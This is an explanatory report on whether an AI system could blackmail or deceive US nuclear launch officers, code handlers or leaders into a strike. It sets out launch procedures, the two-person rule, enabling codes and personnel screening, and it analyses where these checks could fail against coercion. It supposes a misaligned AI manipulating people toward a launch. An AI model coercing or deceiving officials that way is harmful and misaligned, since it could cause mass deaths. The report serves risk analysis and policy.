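# Could an AI system coerce or deceive nuclear launch officers into a strike?

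## Who can order a nuclear strike and who carries it out

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, rules and communications that lets a state's leaders use its nuclear weapons when they decide to and stops anyone else from using them. Herbert Lin (2025) and other researchers have described ways artificial intelligence (AI) could raise the risk of nuclear war. In one scenario, an AI system uses blackmail or deception to make someone in the nuclear chain of command launch, rather than interfering with the weapons directly. The system might be acting for a government or a group, or it might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

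Public worry has mostly focused on a machine that fires the weapons itself. AI Frontiers' commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that this fear has led researchers and policymakers to neglect more realistic threats. It responds to headlines about a King's College London study in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises. US policy already addresses that fear. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, the government promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. In the defence act for 2025, Congress added that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision takes "positive human actions". These commitments keep people in the process, and those people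 could be blackmailed or deceived. The risk depends largely on who they are and what each of them can do. Discussions usually start with the American system because official and academic writers have described it at length, but other nuclear-armed states have different arrangements.

### One person decides

In the United States, only the President can lawfully authorise the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the written rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The Department of Defense restated the rule in 2024.

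The President can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement. In its primer on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service explains that the President may ask senior military leaders for advice, but they must transmit and implement the order, and neither they nor Congress can overrule it. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior military officer, told Congress in writing in 2021 that he was part of a "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command for a launch. He would help authenticate the order, using secret codes to check that it came from someone entitled to give it, and would make sure the President understood the implications.

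Under established protocol, no officer can veto a president's order to use nuclear weapons, but people often get this wrong. In April 2026, a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped President Trump from using the nuclear codes. Newsweek found no corroborating evidence, and International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* pointed out that the story conflicts with this protocol.

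Officers have a duty to refuse an unlawful order, but it is unclear how much of a check this provides. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* cites the military's manual, under which officers may generally infer that an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal". General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, has written that members of the military must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. A Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), is more sceptical, arguing that a determined President could fire and replace anyone who stood in the way. There have also been informal checks. In 1974 Secretary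 of Defense James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch.

All of these checks would work much better against a President who is behaving strangely than against one who acts in good faith on false information, because an order to retaliate would look lawful if everyone on the call believed the attack was real.

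### From warning to launch

Cold War planners designed the American system mainly to respond to a surprise missile attack. The system, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that warn of an attack and carry orders. By some estimates, it comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and radars would pick up the missiles later in their flight. The two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, and the military compares their readings so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Warning teams at Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace warning command, would tell their commanders how confident they were that the attack was real.

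An emergency conference would then begin. Kehler described to Knight-Boyle a "graduated set of activities" in which officers first try to confirm what is happening and then bring in increasingly senior people, ending with the President if necessary. In a sudden massive attack, they would bring the President in immediately. The Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Strategic Command would normally join to explain the warning and the options. Some of them might be out of reach, and the President could ignore the advice of those who joined.

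Once discussion turned to a nuclear strike, the duty officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre would open a more formal decision conference. A military aide always keeps the "football" close to the President. This briefcase holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The President may choose one, ask for a new plan if there is time, or wait. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon is rewriting the guidance behind these options to give more weight to limited strikes.

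To give an order, the President would identify himself with a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The code only shows that the speaker is the President; it cannot fire missiles, though popular accounts of "the nuclear codes" imply that it can. The Secretary of Defense or another official would generally confirm that the order came from the President, but nobody at this step approves or rejects the decision. The order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, and the command centre turns it into a coded message to nuclear forces, called an emergency action message.

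The message goes to the launch officers, the crew members who carry out a launch order. On land, they work in pairs in underground control centres, on alert around the clock. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Minuteman III (LGM-30G)* gives the current force as 400 missiles at three bases. Submarine and bomber crews also receive orders. Each crew authenticates the message before acting on it. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* states that crews can launch "only on authenticated orders" from the President. The order also includes enabling codes that the crew does not hold, and the weapons will not launch without them. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

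Launch officers therefore check that an order is genuine and carry it out, but they do not authorise strikes. The people on the conference above them judge whether a strike is wise and whether the attack that prompted it is really under way, and a crew underground has few means of judging either.

### How long the decision can take

Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines close to shore might take half that time. If the President wanted to respond before the warheads did their damage, detection, assessment, the conference, the order and the launch would all have to fit within that time. Because procedure and readying the weapons take up part of it, some analysts estimate that the President would have under 10 minutes to take in the warning, weigh the options and choose, according to the Congressional Research Service.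 Ronald Reagan wrote after leaving office that a President would have six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

Launch under attack means firing after warning of an incoming strike but before most of its warheads land. James Winnefeld writes in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) that the option exists so that an enemy cannot hope to destroy most of the American forces, their command system and the President before any reply. He considers the arrangement risky and argues for a delayed response.

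The President does not have to launch within the window. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, and missiles on submarines might survive an attack, so a President could wait for the facts and still retaliate. Defenders of the prompt option add that a President would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Critics reply that the United States received false warnings several times during the Cold War, and that a President who had acted on one within the half hour would have started a nuclear war by mistake. The two sides disagree mainly about how a President would behave in those minutes, which is hard to determine from documents.

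Officers have time to ask questions if the President proposes a strike when there is no warning of an incoming attack. The political scientist Peter Feaver, who gave the Senate testimony *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), told senators at the same hearing to distinguish cases in which the military wakes the President from cases in which the President wakes the military. In the second case, Kehler said, his first step would have been to ask his operations centre why the President was calling about nuclear weapons. Feaver told PBS News Hour that there is no "two-man rule" at the very top, so the President decides alone, but he needs others to carry out the decision, and a sudden order would alert all of them.

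This difference matters to anyone trying to cause a launch by deceit. People receiving an order to launch are more likely to delay if it is unexplained than if a convincing false attack gives them a reason for it and a deadline.

### Always and never

Nuclear command systems face what Feaver called the "always/never dilemma". To deter an attack, the weapons must always work when the President orders their use, even after a devastating first strike, but for safety they must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that serve one aim can weaken the other. If a President gave many commanders launch authority in advance, an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing a few leaders, but more people could make a terrible mistake. Locks and checks reduce that danger but add ways for a legitimate order to fail.

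Launch crews feel both pressures, though the "always" side is easy to overlook. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a Strategic Command instruction that measures crew performance as the probability that crews will receive a valid message and "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed". The Air Force also runs a simulated launch of Minuteman missiles about twice a year, most recently in September 2026 at a base in Montana (Eurasia Review, *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*). The better this training works, the more likely a crew is to act on an order that passes its checks, including one based on false information.

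The "never" side depends on authentication, locks and the presence of several people. Feaver ranks hardware below the rules for using it, and the rules below "wetware", the reliability of the people involved. Tight control from above can backfire, because subordinates who find a procedure unworkable invent workarounds that their superiors do not know about. Removing people from the launch sequence has been technically possible for decades, but Feaver calls it foolhardy because people can also notice that something is wrong.

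Knight-Boyle judges that the American system guards strongly against accidental or unauthorised launch, and that the chance of a launch without a presidential order is extremely low. But the system relies on human judgement to prevent a launch that results from miscalculation or misunderstanding.

### Two questions and three groups of people

Whether an AI system could make launch officers fire depends on whether it could get crews to act without an order from the President, or mislead the President into giving a real order, which the crews would then carry out as they should. Most of the safeguards further down the chain of command address the first possibility. They would not stop a genuine order that the President gave because of a false belief.

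How an officer and their colleagues respond also depends on the attacker's method. An officer blackmailed with a threat of harm or exposure knows the strike is wrong. They have a reason to confess, and they must hide the plan from colleagues who have no reason to help. An officer deceived into thinking the strike is right has nothing to hide and may ask colleagues for help in good faith. Those colleagues may catch the error or come to believe it too. An attacker could also combine the methods, for instance by blackmailing one person into deceiving the rest.

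An AI system could try to coerce or deceive three groups: the crews, the people who handle codes and orders between the President and the crews, and the leaders and their advisers. The third group includes officers who assess warnings of attack, because their reports shape the leaders' decision.

| Target | Blackmail | Deception | Has the President given an order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch crews | Officers knowingly try to launch without an order | Officers take a false order for a real one | No |
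| People who handle codes and orders | Staff knowingly help to pass on a false order | Staff accept an impostor as the President, or relay a false order in good faith | No |
| Leaders and their advisers | The President orders a strike under threat, or an adviser knowingly gives false counsel | The President orders a strike in response to an attack that is not happening | Yes |

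## The two-person rule and the codes that unlock weapons

If an attacker threatened both officers in an underground launch crew, or persuaded them that the government was gone and the decision was theirs, they might be willing to fire without an order from the President. The best-known safeguard, the rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, would not stop them, because both officers agree. According to published accounts, they could still do very little, because their missiles will not respond to a launch command without an enabling code, which the crew does not hold.

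### Two people, each able to stop the other

The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) sets out the two-person rule for all the armed services. At least two authorised people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, or with certain components that each service designates, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. A guard who could not tell a routine test from an attempt to arm the weapon would not count as the second person. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, the rule is the most important part of procedural security, and both people must be certified under a reliability programme that screens them before they take up nuclear duties and keeps evaluating them afterwards.

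The U.S. Air Force calls its version the "two-person concept" and applies it in marked "no-lone zones". The *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each team member to act at once to stop an unauthorised step and to report any departure from the rule. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. Team members may lose sight of each other briefly, as long as neither has a chance to tamper with anything.

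A missile crew's launch keys are also too far apart for one person to turn both within the short interval allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, an entry in an online reference work.

These arrangements guard against mistakes as well as sabotage, and they make it harder for a blackmailer to succeed by coercing only one officer. That officer would have to act in front of a colleague who can recognise what is happening and has a duty to stop it. The officer would need to deceive or recruit the colleague, and either attempt could expose the plot.

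U.S. Air Force instructions describe the danger as one person acting alone. *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) was meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot" carry out an unauthorised procedure. The 2020 instruction aims only to "minimize and detect opportunities for a lone individual" to do so. Neither wording covers two people acting together.

### What the Pentagon means by "prevent"

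The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons taken together, and it judges every weapon system against four surety standards:

1. A weapon in an accident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
2. Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority".
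3. No weapon may arm or launch inadvertently, in normal conditions or in any credible abnormal ones.
4. Weapons must have adequate physical security.

A crew that chose to launch without an order would be trying to break the second standard. The first three standards call for measures to "prevent" certain events, but the manual's glossary defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without implying absolute assurance.

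The department sets numerical limits on the risk from malfunctions. The chance that faulty components will set off a warhead before launch must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions. For deliberate acts, analysts study each weapon system for ways that people could launch it without authority, and their assessment may be qualitative. Engineers cannot measure the likelihood of a conspiracy through repeated testing, as they can with a switch's failures. According to the manual, the chance of an unauthorized launch "cannot be completely eliminated". The department restricts the analysts' reports to people with a strict need to know, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

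Commanders may depart from safety rules in an emergency, but they may not fire a weapon without "a valid, properly authenticated nuclear control order". Even officers who believed that a war had begun would have no authority to launch on their own judgement. To deceive them into a strike, an attacker would have to supply something that passed for an order.

### Codes that the crew does not hold

Coded controls limit what people are able to do, even if they all decide to break the rules above. A permissive action link is a device, in or attached to a nuclear weapon system, that blocks arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. American strategic forces also have coded controls in the aircraft, missile or submarine that delivers the weapon.

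| Where the control is | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Warhead (permissive action link or similar device) | Enables the circuits that begin arming |
| Strategic bomber (code enable system) | Enables those circuits for the bombs or cruise missiles on board |
| Land-based intercontinental missile (positive enable system) | Permits launch |
| Ballistic missile submarine | Permits launch |

Bomber, missile and submarine crews receive the unlock code from outside, in the message that carries the President's order. Blackmailing a crew does not help an attacker get the code, because the crew does not have it until the order arrives.

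The Department of Defense makes a weaker claim for the devices inside warheads. According to its manual, these "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts from achieving a nuclear detonation". A delay helps if someone is coming to stop the attempt, and the department's security doctrine has armed forces ready to regain control of a weapon immediately. Staff can also disable some types of warhead without setting them off, and others have a protection system that automatically damages critical parts when it senses tampering. The word "delay" therefore seems to fit thieves or rogue custodians with a weapon in their hands better than launch officers, who are at a distance from the warheads and can reach them only through the launch system.

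*The myth of the big red button*, Wiese's Air Force feature about a missile base in Wyoming, names the National Security Agency and Strategic Command as the suppliers of the codes. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) forbid any individual, courier team or installation team to have, at one time, a combination of codes that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. Because this limit covers teams, the rules account for colleagues who conspire. But they also rely on two-person teams to guard any device that holds readable codes, so the secrecy of the codes depends partly on people outside the launch crews following the two-person rule.

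### The dispute over the zeros

Land-based crews once had the unlock code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later founded the disarmament movement Global Zero, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. According to Blair, the Air Force worried more about obstacles to a prompt launch than about an unauthorised launch, and so undercut President Kennedy's 1962 directive calling for additional safeguards.

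After press reports revived the story, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force whether it was true. The Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered by citing documents, including an unclassified technical manual in force in 1973, according to which the code switches on the relevant panel would normally be set to eight zeros. The launch checklist from the same period had no step for entering a different code. That step first appeared in a manual dated March 1978. Blair also quoted a declassified history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force. The history described a modification to "eliminate the LCC's independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the launch control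 centre (LCC), so that the crew would receive it only in an emergency action message.

The Air Force's denial could be literally true if the zeros were just the position of the switches and the working code was stored elsewhere in the equipment. Even then, the evidence favours Blair on the larger question of whether a crew that wanted to launch needed someone to send it the code. If he quotes the command's history correctly, it did not, because the code was in the control centre with the crew until the modification.

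The change arose from Strategic Air Command's plan to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining officers would go on alert more often, so the command proposed relaxing the two-person rule to let one of them sleep during a shift. Removing the code compensated for the relaxed rule. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, which broke the rule, and that the Air Force had ignored it. Current safety rules still allow one officer to sleep at a time, though both must be awake in specified situations, such as when code materials are out of storage.

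### Neighbouring crews on land, a single crew at sea

A crew that obtained the code would still need a second crew to launch. The two officers in a control centre cast one "launch vote" by carrying out the launch procedure together, and Wiese reports that a launch takes votes from two separate crews. A code controller at the base told Wiese that this keeps a single control centre from "going rogue". An attacker would therefore have to obtain the code and win over at least four officers in two places.

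Under the safety rules, at least two control centres in a squadron must be able to monitor each missile and cancel a launch command during normal operation. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must start cancelling it immediately. The rules also delay a launch command from a single crew by at least 30 minutes, so that other crews have time to notice and stop it. If a control centre could send a command to a missile and no other centre could cancel it, staff must lock that missile in a safe condition. These rules rely partly on the vigilance of other officers to stop a single rogue crew, so the statement that one crew cannot launch alone is a simplification.

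The Air Force built the same network to make sure a real order gets through. Several control centres acting together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, and an aircraft can launch the missiles if the crews on the ground are out of action. Under the safety rules, the aircraft has no access to the missiles until the proper procedures authorise it. An officer who refused to join a launch they believed was a mistake could slow it down, but if the order was valid, their colleagues could probably complete it without them.

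A submarine on patrol has no neighbouring crew that can watch its missiles and cancel a command. Its sailors answer to one captain and depend on the same incoming messages, so they would have few independent ways of finding out if someone misled the captain. For most of the Cold War, American submarines also lacked the coded controls that other strategic forces had. The *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), by the nuclear-risk non-profit NTI, describes how a committee under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick examined whether to add them. A policy review then recommended coded devices on all nuclear weapon systems, submarines included, by 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994* (1994). NTI concludes from secondary sources that the Navy finished installing them in 1996 or 1997.

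Before that, the main barriers to an unauthorised launch at sea were the crew's discipline, its procedures and the number of people who would have had to cooperate. Now a submarine crew needs a code from outside, as a land-based crew does. The change matters more at sea because a submarine has no second crew as a further check.

Much of the 1992 report is still classified. Congress ordered a new independent review of such safeguards in 2022, and the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

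### When two people are not independent

The two-person rule offers protection because the second officer is free to object. If both officers face the same threat, believe the same false story or have grown used to covering for each other, the second officer adds much less protection than the rule is meant to provide.

The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the general argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about adding guards to nuclear facilities. Engineers add backups on the assumption that they will fail independently. Sagan identified three ways this can go wrong. The first is common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once or an added safeguard creates a new route to disaster. Each new guard, for example, is another insider who might betray the facility. The second is shirking, in which people neglect their duties because each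 assumes somebody else is checking. The third is overcompensation, in which managers feel safer with the extra protection and take more risks elsewhere.

The Minuteman codes probably made an unauthorised launch harder overall, even though the command added them so that it could relax a human safeguard. If Blair is right about the sleeping crews, that safeguard was already weak, and the codes did not depend on anyone staying awake.

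The larger worry with blackmail and deception is common-cause failure, where a single attack compromises both officers. The two-person rule relies on the officers acting independently, and an attacker could undermine that by threatening both or showing both the same convincing fabrication. Separation between crews helps, because officers in another control centre have their own colleagues and may notice something the first pair missed, but it helps less if the same attacker can reach them too.

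Launch officers have colluded on a large scale, though to cheat on exams. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that investigators had implicated 34 officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in cheating on a proficiency test (Garamone, *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*). The count soon rose to 92. By March it had reached 100, half of the base's 200 launch officers (ABC News, *9 Air Force Commanders Fired for Cheating Scandal*, 2014). Investigators could not substantiate the allegations against nine of them (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*). In the end, 79 officers and 10 leaders were punished (Lyle, *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force*). PBS described a core group of four officers, known as the "librarians".

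The silence around the cheating is more relevant here than the cheating itself. The U.S. Air Force said at a press briefing that the 92 included officers who had known something about the cheating and not reported it. These officers had a formal duty to speak up. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), like the regulation it replaced, makes people with nuclear duties responsible for their own reliability and for reporting concerns about others. Their superiors did not catch the cheating either. Investigators found it during a separate drug inquiry, and their final report acknowledged that it might otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Newstalk KGVO. The report also found that senior commanders had demanded perfect test scores while tacitly condoning some of the shortcuts.

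The case shows that shared pressure can turn colleagues who are supposed to check on each other into a group that keeps a secret, and that a formal duty to report may not be enough to make them speak up. A blackmailer would want the same silence, at least during the early stages, when the demands were small. But the case is not evidence that half a missile base might join in a launch. The officers were protecting their careers in a system where a less than perfect score could hurt them, and many may have thought that sharing answers did no harm. A colleague who kept quiet about that might well react differently to an attempt to start a nuclear war.

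Even if all 100 officers had agreed to launch, they would still have needed an enabling code from outside the base.

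## Blackmailing an officer

A blackmailed launch officer would know that the strike was wrong and would have to hide the plan from a partner trained to notice it. A launch is such a terrible act that few threats could outweigh it. Even so, the American military treats blackmail as a danger to its nuclear forces. People with nuclear duties have debts, secrets and families like anyone else, and an attacker could demand something much smaller than a launch.

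### What a blackmailer needs

Blackmail works best on someone who believes the threat, would lose less by obeying than by refusing, and has no safe way to report it.

An officer might be vulnerable to blackmail because they are hiding an affair, a debt or past drug use, or because they have relatives living under a hostile government. A forged recording might frighten even an officer with nothing to hide, if they expected colleagues to believe it.

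The victim also has to believe that the blackmailer will carry out the threat if the victim refuses, and won't if the victim obeys. Spies can often persuade themselves that obeying will keep them safe, because a foreign intelligence service wants to protect a source who may be useful for years. A launch officer would be useful only once, so they would have little reason to trust a stranger's promise to keep quiet or leave their family alone after a nuclear launch, and no way to enforce it.

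The biggest obstacle is that obeying could do far more harm than being exposed. Exposure could end a career or a marriage, and perhaps lead to prison, but a launch could kill huge numbers of people and bring retaliation against the officer's own country. A threat to kill the officer's child is far more serious, and a terrified parent may not reason calmly, but retaliation would endanger the same child. The officer could also reply, truthfully, that the crew does not have the enabling code. A frightened officer could stall, because an outsider would struggle to tell a refusal from a failed attempt.

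Smaller demands, such as handing over a document or keeping quiet about a colleague, may seem less bad than exposure, particularly if the victim does not know what the blackmailer is planning. This makes the staff who handle codes and orders more likely targets than launch crews, although two-person teams guard the most sensitive material. A victim who gives in once also has a new and worse secret to protect. But each further demand is another chance to report the blackmailer, and the reasons to do so get stronger as the demands come closer to a launch.

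Whether an officer can safely report a blackmail threat depends mostly on the military. An officer who can confess to a commander without ruining their future has much less to fear from a blackmailer.

### Screening for secrets

Both members of a two-person team need certification from the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). Its Department of Defense manual divides nuclear jobs into "critical" and "controlled" positions. Missile crews, bomber crews and submarine commanders hold critical positions, as do people who control or use emergency action messages and the codes that authenticate them. Most guards hold controlled positions. The programme therefore covers the crews and the people who pass orders to them, but not the President, because it applies only to the department's own organisations and their contractors.

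A certifying official judges each candidate's reliability before they take up a post. The official interviews the candidate in person and reads their personnel file, while medical staff review their health records. Candidates must take drug tests, and those for critical positions must also be eligible for a Top Secret clearance, normally based on a background investigation completed within the past five years. Investigators repeat the check every five years, and some people in command-and-control posts face random polygraph tests.

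Monitoring continues after certification, since someone who is reliable at 24 may run up debts or begin drinking at 26. Certifying officials must watch how people behave and perform "on a frequent and consistent basis". They also rely on reports that everyone in the programme must make about themselves and others. People whose normal duties keep them out of sight must agree to let officials review material such as police records, credit reports and mental health records. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds a drug test every calendar year for certified military personnel.

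The manual lists nine groups of suitability factors, including criminal conduct, alcohol, money problems and misuse of computer systems. Blackmail comes under personal conduct. Officials should consider whether someone is hiding information, or doing something in private, that could damage their standing if it came out or leave them "susceptible to blackmail". Debt is a separate factor, on the reasoning that people who are financially overextended may turn to crime for money. Unexplained wealth also counts against someone because it may be the proceeds of crime.

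Officials may also give credit to someone who has "taken positive steps to eliminate vulnerability to coercion". An officer who tells a spouse about an affair, or arranges to repay a debt, removes much of a blackmailer's leverage. The manual leaves the decision to the certifying official's "overall common sense judgment", so the same secret might end one officer's nuclear career and not another's.

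If a concern arises, the certifying official can suspend someone from nuclear duties without starting proceedings to remove them permanently. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year. This is probably the programme's most useful tool against blackmail in progress, because it can keep an officer who reports a threat away from the weapons while investigators look into it, even if the blackmailer still has leverage over the officer.

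The programme is better at finding existing weaknesses than at predicting a threat. Credit checks and interviews may turn up a gambling debt, but they would not reveal that someone was about to threaten an officer's family or forge a recording. Either could happen to an officer with a clean record, and the military would then depend on that officer to report it.

### The price of speaking up

Officers have reasons to stay silent. If a certifying official decides that an officer no longer meets the standards, the programme decertifies the officer, who then loses their nuclear post. The official must give written reasons, and a more senior reviewing official must approve the decision, which then goes on the officer's permanent record. The certifying official can decertify an officer simply because they have lost confidence in them. An officer considering confessing to something embarrassing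 cannot know in advance how a commander will react.

Some confessions leave the commander no choice, because the programme must remove anyone it finds to have "ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks". An officer who took such a drug once as a student and never told anyone would lose their certification by admitting it. The programme can reinstate people only if the reason for their removal no longer exists, and it is hard to see how that could apply to something in the past. The rule may keep some unsuitable people away from nuclear weapons, but it also creates a secret that an officer cannot safely report and a blackmailer could use. By contrast, the manual does not automatically disqualify candidates who used cannabis before joining the military.

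The Pentagon has tried to make it less risky for personnel to be honest. Under its *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), decertification is neither a punishment nor a basis for disciplinary action, and it does not necessarily count against a person's suitability for other work. Officials can take a more favourable view of someone who corrects a false statement promptly, before being confronted with the facts. A doctor can also recommend taking a victim of sexual assault off nuclear duty without telling the certifying official about the assault.

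That last arrangement deals with the problem better than a general assurance does, because it lets an officer leave duty without public exposure. A young missile officer may well feel that losing the job they trained for is a punishment, whatever the policy calls it. The cheating at Malmstrom showed how long officers would keep quiet to protect their careers.

Complete leniency would not work either, because commanders who excused every admitted problem would leave some officers with serious addictions or debts in charge of nuclear weapons. But commanders can be strict about who stays on duty and still be much gentler in how they otherwise treat people who come forward. The case for gentleness is strongest when someone is under threat, because the military gains far more from learning about a blackmailer than from punishing the victim's original mistake.

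### Why Americans have spied

Espionage cases give the best published evidence on why Americans in trusted positions betray that trust. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Pentagon research centre PERSEREC, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Coercion was the sole or main motive for five of them (about 2%) and played some part for 11 (about 5%).

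| Motive | People for whom it was the sole or main motive | People for whom it played any part |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 102 | 136 |
| Divided loyalties | 52 | 65 |
| Disgruntlement | 27 | 59 |
| Ingratiation (pleasing a friend, relative or handler) | 19 | 40 |
| Coercion | 5 | 11 |
| Recognition or ego | 2 | 27 |
| Thrills | 2 | 25 |

All five people who spied mainly because of coercion began before 1980. Herbig attributes the decline largely to two changes. After the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, communist governments could no longer threaten relatives trapped in Eastern Europe. Growing acceptance of homosexuality also made threats to reveal someone's sexual orientation much less effective. Under the PRP manual, officials may no longer disqualify anyone for their sexual orientation. Society and the government weakened this form of blackmail by making the secret less damaging, without having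 to get better at detecting it. Herbig adds that terrorist groups might bring new kinds of coercion based on threats of violence.

The figures are approximate because Herbig's team worked from published sources and had to judge which motive mattered most. The count of coerced spies could be too high, because spies who are caught tend to describe their motives generously, and claiming to have acted under pressure sounds better than admitting to greed. The count could also be too low if some coerced spies were never caught.

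A low share does not prove that blackmail usually fails. Intelligence services may have had little need for it, since 60% of the Americans who began spying after 1990 volunteered. Someone seeking a nuclear launch could not expect many volunteers and might have more reason to use threats. The study also covers only espionage, so its figures cannot show how often anyone has tried to coerce a crew into launching, or how an officer would respond.

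People who resisted and reported a threat are missing too, because they committed no offence. Janos Szmolka, a US Army warrant officer, was one of them. According to case summaries from DHRA, a Defense Department personnel agency, Hungarian military intelligence approached Szmolka in 1977 while he was visiting his mother in Hungary, and made implied threats against his relatives there. He reported the approach and agreed to work as a double agent under Army control. The Hungarians paid him $3,000 for film of unclassified documents and offered $100,000 for secrets about weapons and codes. In 1982 the operation led to the arrest of their courier, Otto Gilbert, who received 15 years in prison.

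The Hungarians had real leverage over Szmolka but still failed, because he could report them to the Army, and the Army used what he told it. His is a single case, but it shows that threatening someone's family does not always make them obey, even when the demand is for documents, far less than a launch.

Money has been a more reliable way to obtain secrets, including those about codes. Joseph Helmich, an Army warrant officer who looked after cipher materials, had severe financial problems when he approached the Soviet embassy in Paris. Between 1963 and 1966 he sold the Soviet Union material on a widely used American cipher system for about $131,000. His unexplained wealth raised suspicion in 1964, but he was not arrested until 1981. In 1982 Brian Horton, a sailor in a nuclear strike planning branch, wrote to the Soviet embassy once and telephoned it four times, offering information about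 the American nuclear war plan. Prosecutors said he wanted between $1,000 and $3,000. He handed over nothing classified and received a six-year sentence.

People who pass secrets often have more than one motive. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, gave secrets to Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who treated him to meals and gambling trips and suggested he might get a lucrative job. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was sending it to China. A hidden camera recorded Bergersen worrying that he would go to jail if anyone found out about a report he was sharing, but he shared it anyway. Kuo had not needed to threaten him, and the friendship and the false story probably made the act feel less like a betrayal.

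### Christopher Cooke

Christopher Cooke had the job closest to the one in the AI scenario of any officer in these records. He was a second lieutenant and the deputy commander of a Titan II nuclear missile crew in Kansas. In late 1980 he began phoning and visiting the Soviet embassy in Washington, and he offered classified information. DHRA describes him as acting "on his own volition". Investigators never fully established his motive. He reportedly wanted to build credentials with the Soviets for academic research, and he had applied at least twice to join the CIA.

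Accounts of the damage differ. In The Press' *Missile officer held* (1981), a Reuters report, Strategic Air Command sources said that Cooke had had access to launch codes but that the command changed them often. They doubted that he could have revealed much of value about targets. But The Christian Science Monitor's *No spy charge to be filed in missile data transfer* (1981) reported that the information was so sensitive that targets and codes for the Titans had to be changed. A later Air Force memo, quoted in Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), called the case perhaps the worst security breach in the service's history. The memo is probably the better guide, since the sources spoke within days of the arrest and had an interest in calming the public.

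Schlosser also writes that Cooke kept serving on missile alerts for five months after his first contact with the embassy was detected. A finding in the court record may help explain why. A military judge found that Air Force investigators told Strategic Air Command of their suspicions in the last days of April 1981, months after the contacts began. If so, the warning probably didn't reach the people who could take Cooke off duty soon enough. Continuing evaluation cannot work if commanders don't hear what other parts of the government know.

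The Air Force took Cooke into custody on 5 May. According to Judge Fletcher in *Cooke v. Orser*, the head of Strategic Air Command wanted to prosecute Cooke but also wanted to know at once "what damage he has done to the country". Investigators questioned Cooke for about four days without advising him of his rights, and told him they were not seeking a prosecution. On 7 May he signed a 17-page statement that largely cleared him, but the investigators increasingly doubted it.

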